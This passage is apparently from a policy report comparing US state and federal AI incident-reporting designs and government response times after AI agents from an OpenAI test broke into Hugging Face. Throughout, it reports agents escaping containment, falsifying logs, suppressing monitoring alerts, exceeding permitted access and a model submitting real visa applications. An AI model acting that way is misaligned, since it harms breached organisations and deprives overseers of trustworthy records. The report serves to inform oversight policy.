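| 9 September | 50 | A Senate subcommittee chairman sends OpenAI 16 questions |
| 29 or 30 September | 70 or 71 | California's subpoena |
| 30 September | 71 | Senate hearing on rogue AI agents |
| 16 November | 118 | California's lawsuit |

At the July hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte used the attack to argue for more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, according to FedScoop. Nobody there was investigating the attack. The first questions came from House Democrats, who sent OpenAI 23 and asked for answers by 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. A pair of letters to OpenAI and Anthropic carried 51 signatures, but the signatories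 were in the minority and could not force an answer (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, was able to act after the Hugging Face hack. He subpoenaed OpenAI for its safety protocols, records of its models' behaviour and an account of all damage from the attack, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. Earlier in August, he and 14 other Republican attorneys general had told the company to preserve its documents. OpenAI replied that it would share a technical report with the authorities once it completed its review. The report came out two days after the subpoena.

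The Senate took longer. In a September letter, Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee on disaster management, wrote that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry and that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). He gave the company until 1 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Krishnan reports that the hearing closed without agreement on next steps. The day before the hearing, ten weeks after the attack became public, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was still advising Congress on how to investigate (Toh, 2026, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*).

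A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September, nearly seven weeks before California did. Liu reports that the group wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

The table covers only public steps, so it would omit, for example, an official's telephone call to OpenAI on 22 July. It also includes some steps that do not belong, such as the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI laboratories. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this investigation the first official US enforcement action concerning rogue agents. It became public on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI's announcement. Hawley's letter relied on evidence that appeared after July, so he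 spent part of his 50 days waiting for facts.

Almost everything in the table is also a request for information. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight, Tom's Hardware reported around the time of California's subpoena (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Governor Newsom signed an executive order that called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, among other things. California's legislators questioned company executives at a hearing. By 28 October, when Leathley (2026) reported on the hearing in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 99 days had passed.

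In the 118 days before California's lawsuit, METR's time horizon would have grown by about 95% if it doubled every four months, and by about 150% if it doubled every 89 days. If a court eventually orders OpenAI to test its models differently, the order will apply to models much more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### Would shorter deadlines help?

Some people who want better notice think the deadlines are too long. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours when California's 15 days was already an option, and Newsom's expert panel recommended a shorter period in November.

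Notice can prevent harm only if the harm takes longer to unfold than detection, notification and response combined. Suppose detection and response together take five days. With a 72-hour deadline, notice can prevent harm that takes more than eight days to unfold. With a 15-day deadline, it can prevent harm that takes more than 20. The shorter deadline therefore makes a difference only when the harm takes between eight and 20 days. If the government is slower, and detection and response take 30 days, this range stays the same length but shifts to between 33 and 45 days.

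Some serious cases fall inside such a band. Thieves may need a couple of weeks to move stolen weights somewhere safe and start using them, and an agent that has copied itself outside the company may keep spreading until someone looks for it. In these cases, reporting 12 days earlier could decide the outcome, and a short early report takes the developer little work. But California doesn't require a report of either event until someone is hurt, so cutting its deadline from 15 days to three would not bring those reports any sooner.

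### Would wider triggers help more?

This is why Arnold and Llerena see the triggers as the weak point. They accept that a few of the most severe incidents need a fast response from the police and others, but think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could have longer deadlines as long as companies had to report them. An event outside the triggers has no deadline, so the statutory period in the inequality is infinite, and no improvement elsewhere can make up for that.

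Events in 2026 mostly support them. Cal OES said the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, and none of the three developments described above would have triggered an incident report anywhere.

Wider triggers would leave a small office to find the urgent reports among many more. Ziosi and her co-authors list incident triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Poor triage can add weeks to the response time, which would offset part of the benefit of wider triggers. Wider incident triggers would still miss a gradual change like the one at Anthropic.

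### Are governments too slow for either to matter?

Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, said in an open letter of 4 September that the pace of progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, with independent verification, but did not present it as a replacement for government action.

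The dates in the table help quantify their worry. If a government takes 34 days to issue its first subpoena, cutting the deadline from 15 days to three shortens the total from 49 days to 37, about a quarter. If the relevant response is a lawsuit on day 118, the total falls by 9%. On these figures, a government that wanted to act sooner would gain far more by speeding up its own procedures than by shortening the developer's deadline. Congress was also out of session for much of the time. Representative Lori Trahan, who wanted hearings and a vote on an AI oversight bill, said they should happen "when Congress returns", FedScoop reports.

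But how quickly a government can respond depends on the action. An official can warn Modal's customer by telephone in an hour, while an injunction takes months, so a prompt report may be very useful for the warning and almost useless for the injunction. The export controls on Mythos and Fable also suggest that the federal government can act on a particular model when it already has the power and a reason to use it. Some of the delay came from having too little information, since a fuller first report would have contained the records and list of damage sought by subpoena.

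Preparation could help governments respond faster without any change to the reporting laws. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor's theft of a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It draws on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose form and timing they do not know. Officials who have rehearsed a theft of weights should already know whom to call and which legal power to use, so they can spend the first days after a report searching for the thieves. They still need the report to begin, so the events that trigger reporting remain important even when governments are slow to act, although the exact number of days allowed matters less.

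### When faster notice leads to worse decisions

Early notice also has drawbacks. It can distract the people trying to contain an incident and push officials into decisions before they know the facts.

The Hugging Face attack shows how little may be known in the first days. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was. An official who felt obliged to act that day might have suspected a criminal group or a foreign state and spent the next four days investigating the wrong suspect. Cal OES, too, gave legislators its view of the attack before the evidence of falsified logs came out.

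More time does not guarantee accuracy either. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from the Pennsylvania attorney general's office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had been testing the model internally and had not released it, as the company had said in its first public announcement.

The argument for caution applies mostly to decisions that are hard to reverse. If an early report turns out to be wrong, companies that were warned will have spent a few hours checking, while a ban on a model could cost its developer a great deal and be difficult to withdraw. An early, uncertain report is therefore enough for a warning, and officials can wait for better evidence before they consider a ban. They may not wait, though, because a minister formally notified of an incident may feel that doing nothing looks negligent.

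### If AI research speeds up

The calculations above all assume that progress continues at its recent pace. Ziosi and her co-authors name recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and possibly causes an "intelligence explosion", as a new challenge that California will have to respond to. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do all of this research could improve their successors faster and faster, even without additional chips. They expect training time and the computing power needed for experiments to slow this process but probably not prevent it.

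A fixed reporting interval would then cover more and more change. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, the time horizon would grow by about 40% in 15 days and almost eightfold in a quarter. A quarterly summary would be as out of date as a yearly one is now, and the time horizon would double nearly four times during a 118-day response time.

People disagree about how close this is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results of both attempts. Anthropic's 26% is the share of its own work that Claude leads. It doesn't measure the quality of the resulting research, and people still supervise that work. If the sceptics are right, quarterly reports will be adequate for years. If they are wrong,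 the first sign would probably be a change in figures like Anthropic's, which no developer has to report.

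## Other ways to design the duty

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and researchers proposed several alternatives to the current rules. They would change what companies report, when they report it, who receives the report or who makes it. None had become law by early December.

The White House also demanded disclosure without waiting for a law. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had failed to load a practice copy of a visa form. The model then found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. As Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of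 designing a reporting process. Until that process exists, companies have no definition of an incident and no starting point for measuring "immediately".

### Reports without proof of harm

The smallest useful change to the state laws would be to stop requiring an injury. Arnold and Llerena think a law should at least cover model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They would prefer a broader test based on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security could all qualify. Officials could adjust the list of reportable events by regulation, since an event that is surprising in 2026 may be well understood two years later.

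The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill, makes the smaller change. It keeps SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident but removes the injury requirement from weight theft and loss of control. A company that discovered a theft would have 72 hours to report it, whether or not anyone used the stolen copy. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have counted as loss of control, with a report due by 23 July.

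That bill does not define loss of control any better than California did. A developer could argue that agents pursuing their assigned goal by forbidden means are disobedient but not out of control, and its lawyers could spend weeks on the question. Arnold and Llerena would let either loss of control or deception trigger a report, but would not require either one. If an agent breaks into another company, that should be enough to require a report.

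On 21 August, OpenAI asked for an amendment to SB 53. In the passage that Chen quotes, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The passage does not mention reporting such conduct. Monitoring would shorten the time developers take to detect intrusions, which no deadline can do, but Cal OES would learn nothing more unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

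The request would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and also the access to Australia's Medicare portal if those agents were in training or evaluation. It would probably not have covered the German wiki, where the agents mostly edited pages that anyone can edit. The monitoring duty would also not cover an agent that broke into OpenAI's own systems, although the company separately asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls.

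California has not amended SB 53. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, and the new legislature convenes on 7 December. The law's author, Scott Wiener, is leaving the state senate for Congress. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it into force at once.

### Notice of a dangerous capability

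Even without an injury requirement, an incident law does not help if a model turns out to be dangerous in a test and nothing goes wrong. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 25 June that would cover this case. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks. Those developers would have seven days to report from the date they know, or reasonably believe, that any of the following has occurred:

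- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- someone steals model weights, or comes credibly close to it, or a model tries to move the weights out itself;
- a model has abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a model shows, "when unprompted", that it can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for security;
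- one of these events was likely and only luck, or somebody else's action, prevented it.

The last item brings back near misses, which the EU dropped from its definition. It leaves out events that the developer's own safeguards stopped.

A report would also have to give the date the company discovered the information. The state forms include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so an official cannot tell from them how long the company waited. Commerce could demand records by subpoena and impose fines of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate violation.

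The bill would have had its greatest effect on capability findings. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra. If it first formed a reasonable belief about Astra's abilities that day, its report would have been due on 14 August, 20 days before release. The duty would probably have begun earlier, because the bill sets a lower threshold than Critical. Anthropic would have had to describe the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview to Commerce within a week of recognising them. A report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due by 27 July.

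The clause on AI research is less effective than it looks, because a company could say that a model working on assigned projects is not "unprompted". Anthropic's figure of 26% counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. Deleting "unprompted" from the clause would fix most of the problem.

None of these reports would have arrived even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Moran introduced it. Commerce would have had 180 days, until 22 December, to name the covered models.

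Supporters stress how little the bill interferes with companies. In Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says the government needs "a reliable window" into models that develop dangerous capabilities. According to the same announcement, Commerce would tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about evidence that a model can improve itself. But the bill applies the 48-hour deadline only to an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and gives Commerce 30 days to pass on other reports.

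A duty triggered by a model's capabilities could require a report to Commerce for nearly every new release, because once one model can materially help an attacker, nearly every later one can too. Commerce would set the thresholds, however, and could raise them. A short report on each markedly stronger model would also give officials roughly the information they lack now.

The bill also offers companies unusual protections in exchange for reporting. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. Governments could still use the report to prevent a risk to public safety, to enforce the reporting duty itself, or as a reason to look for independent evidence. These protections would remove much of the incentive to stay silent that exists under SB 53. But the line between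 preventing a risk and regulating a company is unclear. If an agency ordered a developer to change its test environment after reading a report, it could expect the developer to sue on the grounds that the order was regulation.

### Short notices and regular reports

Arnold and Llerena would keep short deadlines for the most severe incidents and relax them for many others, so that companies can concentrate on containing the damage. If fast reporting would interfere with containment, the law could require only a simple notice at first. The full report would be due once the company had resolved the incident, or earlier if officials asked for it.

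In the Hugging Face case, officials would have learned nothing from the simple notice beyond what OpenAI had announced publicly, so the full report matters more. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement. A law could have set the report's date and contents in advance. Moran's bill partly does this by requiring supplemental reports as material information becomes available, while the three states only allow a company to amend what it has filed.

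The weakness of a relaxed deadline is that the company decides whether an event is urgent at the outset, when it knows least. A delay could also leave other victims, such as Modal's customer, without a warning. A two-stage duty addresses this weakness if the company must send the short notice for every event, including those that look minor.

Regular reports are another option, suited to changes that don't happen on a specific date. Arnold and Llerena want these reports to focus on unreleased models, because developers are likely to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. They cite METR's argument that a fixed schedule saves time and removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks of using their models internally every three months, unless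 the government agrees to another schedule.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers disclose every quarter how far they have automated AI research, and again whenever that changes materially. If officials had defined a material change as ten percentage points, and Anthropic's automated share had grown at a constant monthly rate from 1% in February to 26% in August, the company would have reported 5% in May and then had to file again in July and August. The July filing would have shown the rapid growth less than a quarter after the May report.

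A quarterly report cannot help during a fast attack, but it may describe the conditions that lead to one. A report due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents attacked Hugging Face, could have mentioned the irregular activity in May. However, the company would have written the report itself and might have left that activity out.

### Reports by outsiders

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that AI agents had breached, government evaluators and the AI firms themselves. Several proposals would give outsiders a formal role in reporting.

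Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk". Developers would test for serious risks and report major safety incidents themselves. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft is private and may change.

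The FRONTIER Act has a more detailed version for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a licensed verification organisation with access to its records, staff and systems. The organisation would have three reporting duties:

- an assessment for the government at least every six months;
- a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds;
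- a referral to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The 72-hour duties would probably have produced no notifications in 2026. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed came near $1 billion in damage or mass deaths. The seven-day duty is more promising, because an evaluator that had approved OpenAI's containment measures and then learned in May that agents were getting round them would have had to tell the government within a week. But the evaluator might not have found out, since the bill grants access on request and an evaluator has to know what to request.

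Evaluators who work inside a company would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary, and neither sets a deadline for notifying a government.

An evaluator may hesitate to report a developer it depends on for income. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing a licence. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on whether evaluators remained independent. But the developer would still choose its evaluator, and the bill would shield evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government assign some audits, which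 deals with the problem more directly. Every version leaves a determination lag, because each deadline starts when the evaluator reaches its conclusion.

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but European rules did not require an independent investigation afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new outside assessment after a critical safety incident, without the limits that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research.

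### One federal recipient and the dispute over state law

From January 2027, a developer whose agents caused a reportable incident might have to notify Cal OES, New York's new office, two agencies in Illinois and the European AI Office. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats the three state laws as one approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies can reasonably ask why they must comply separately in each state.

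Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. State attorneys general could choose to receive copies, and those who did could sue for violations. The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft behind the bill, gave companies 15 days to report incidents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong commentary, welcomes the bill's cut to 72 hours but points out that the government could see far more than it could act on.

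The Secretary of Commerce would still have more power to act than any state agency. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. In June 2026 Commerce had to use export controls for a similar purpose. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone until 1 July because it could not check nationality in real time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

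States would give up some of their own authority in exchange for the single recipient. No state could impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors. The clause appears to cover existing laws as well, because the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. Laws that apply to everyone would remain, so California could still have brought its nuisance and unfair-competition case against OpenAI.

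Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A ceiling is risky because federal policy can reverse quickly, as it did when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. If a future administration stopped enforcing the act, states could not use their own rules to require the lost reports.

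The bill's defenders can argue that California would gain from the exchange. The federal triggers are wider than SB 53's, the deadline is 12 days shorter, and the state's attorney general could still read the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a narrow override only if the federal framework is strong, and would otherwise leave every state law on frontier AI in place.

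Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. An outline she released on 19 November would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Overriding only weaker laws would leave states free to set stricter rules, but it would also keep some of the duplication that the bill was supposed to end. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

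### The AI Kill Switch Act and its exclusion for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. They cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Covered incidents include:

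- sabotage of a shutdown instruction;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended.

All of them must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, and Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The sponsors probably did not intend this. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

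One counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. A court might accept this argument, but officials deciding within days whether to shut down a model should not have to depend on it. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others, which leaves room for dispute over whether it applies to the unreleased model.

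The wording in SB 53 and Moran's own bill would fix the exclusion, because both exempt only behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. The developer would then have had to report the attack by 4 August, the deadline that SB 53 would have set.

The bill as drafted would work better for the agents that could suppress monitoring alerts inside OpenAI, if they did so in ordinary work and OpenAI also sold the system involved. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office promises that the bill would "preserve forensic records" so that people can learn from failures. But companies would have to preserve those records only after a government order, which requires a covered incident.

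### Prospects after the November election

All three House bills are still in committee, according to the available records. Moran's bill is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), an entry on the bill-tracking site LegiScan. The FRONTIER Act is before both that committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

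Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, assuming every Democrat voted to override. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), identifies bipartisan openings but calls the timing uncertain. It also describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, under which developers would promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. These categories are close to Arnold and Llerena's list.

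### Objections to wider reporting

A rough calculation shows how many trivial reports an office might receive. If five developers each reported 80 events a year, about the number of losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI, the office would receive 400 reports a year, or about eight a week. The two employees proposed for Cal OES could read that many. A rule that covered every attempt by an agent to cheat on a task would produce far more. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, which suits frequent minor events.

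Somebody would still have to pick out the urgent reports, a triage problem that Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment raise. That person might be able to start by checking whether the harm is continuing, whether other organisations have the same weakness, and whether the event contradicts what officials believed about the model. The state forms include none of these questions, so wider triggers would need a better form.

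A more serious problem is that a company may stop looking for problems it would have to report. A duty that begins when a company learns of a problem falls most heavily on the company that monitors its agents best. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment triggers a report and the law sets no minimum for assessments, a company has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. Each of the proposals offers only part of an answer. OpenAI's amendment would make monitoring compulsory, Anthropic's draft would require tests, and Moran's bill would limit the legal consequences of an honest report.

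Reports on stolen weights or unpatched flaws would also be valuable to spies, and a single federal office would hold all of them. Moran's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act both exempt reports from public-records laws. Officials could reduce the risk further by letting companies leave technical details out of the first notice and reading those details at the companies' premises. In Europe, though, secrecy keeps outsiders from judging how well the duty works. Herbosch notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office. He favours a broader reading of the EU's AI Act and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

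Compliance cost is a weak objection to short incident reports. It is a stronger objection to annual audits, but the FRONTIER Act would require audits only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. If each audit cost $3 million, three years of audits would cost less than 1% of that.

### Which events each design would reveal

The table assumes that the developer is large enough for each rule to apply and that its models are on sale. "Regular reports" refers to the disclosures on automated research that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

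| Design | Time allowed | Weights stolen, no injury | Agents leave a test and attack another company | Model passes a dangerous-capability test | Agent disables monitoring in ordinary work | AI takes over much of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | None named | No | Company must watch for it; no report named | No | No | No |
| Arnold and Llerena's wider triggers | Brief notice if urgent, full report later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in regular reports |
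| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days | Yes | Yes | Yes, for cyber and weapons | Yes | Only if "unprompted" and serious for security |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | 72 hours | Yes | Yes, as loss of control | Only in a quarterly summary or at release | Probably, as loss of control | Only if a quarterly summary covers it |
| Outside evaluators under the FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, 7 days or 6 months | Probably, as a security failure | Probably, as a containment failure | Yes, if safeguards no longer suffice | Probably, if the evaluator sees the logs | Only if it raises catastrophic risk |
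| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 15 days | No | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Regular reports | Quarterly, and after a material change | No | No | No | No | Yes |
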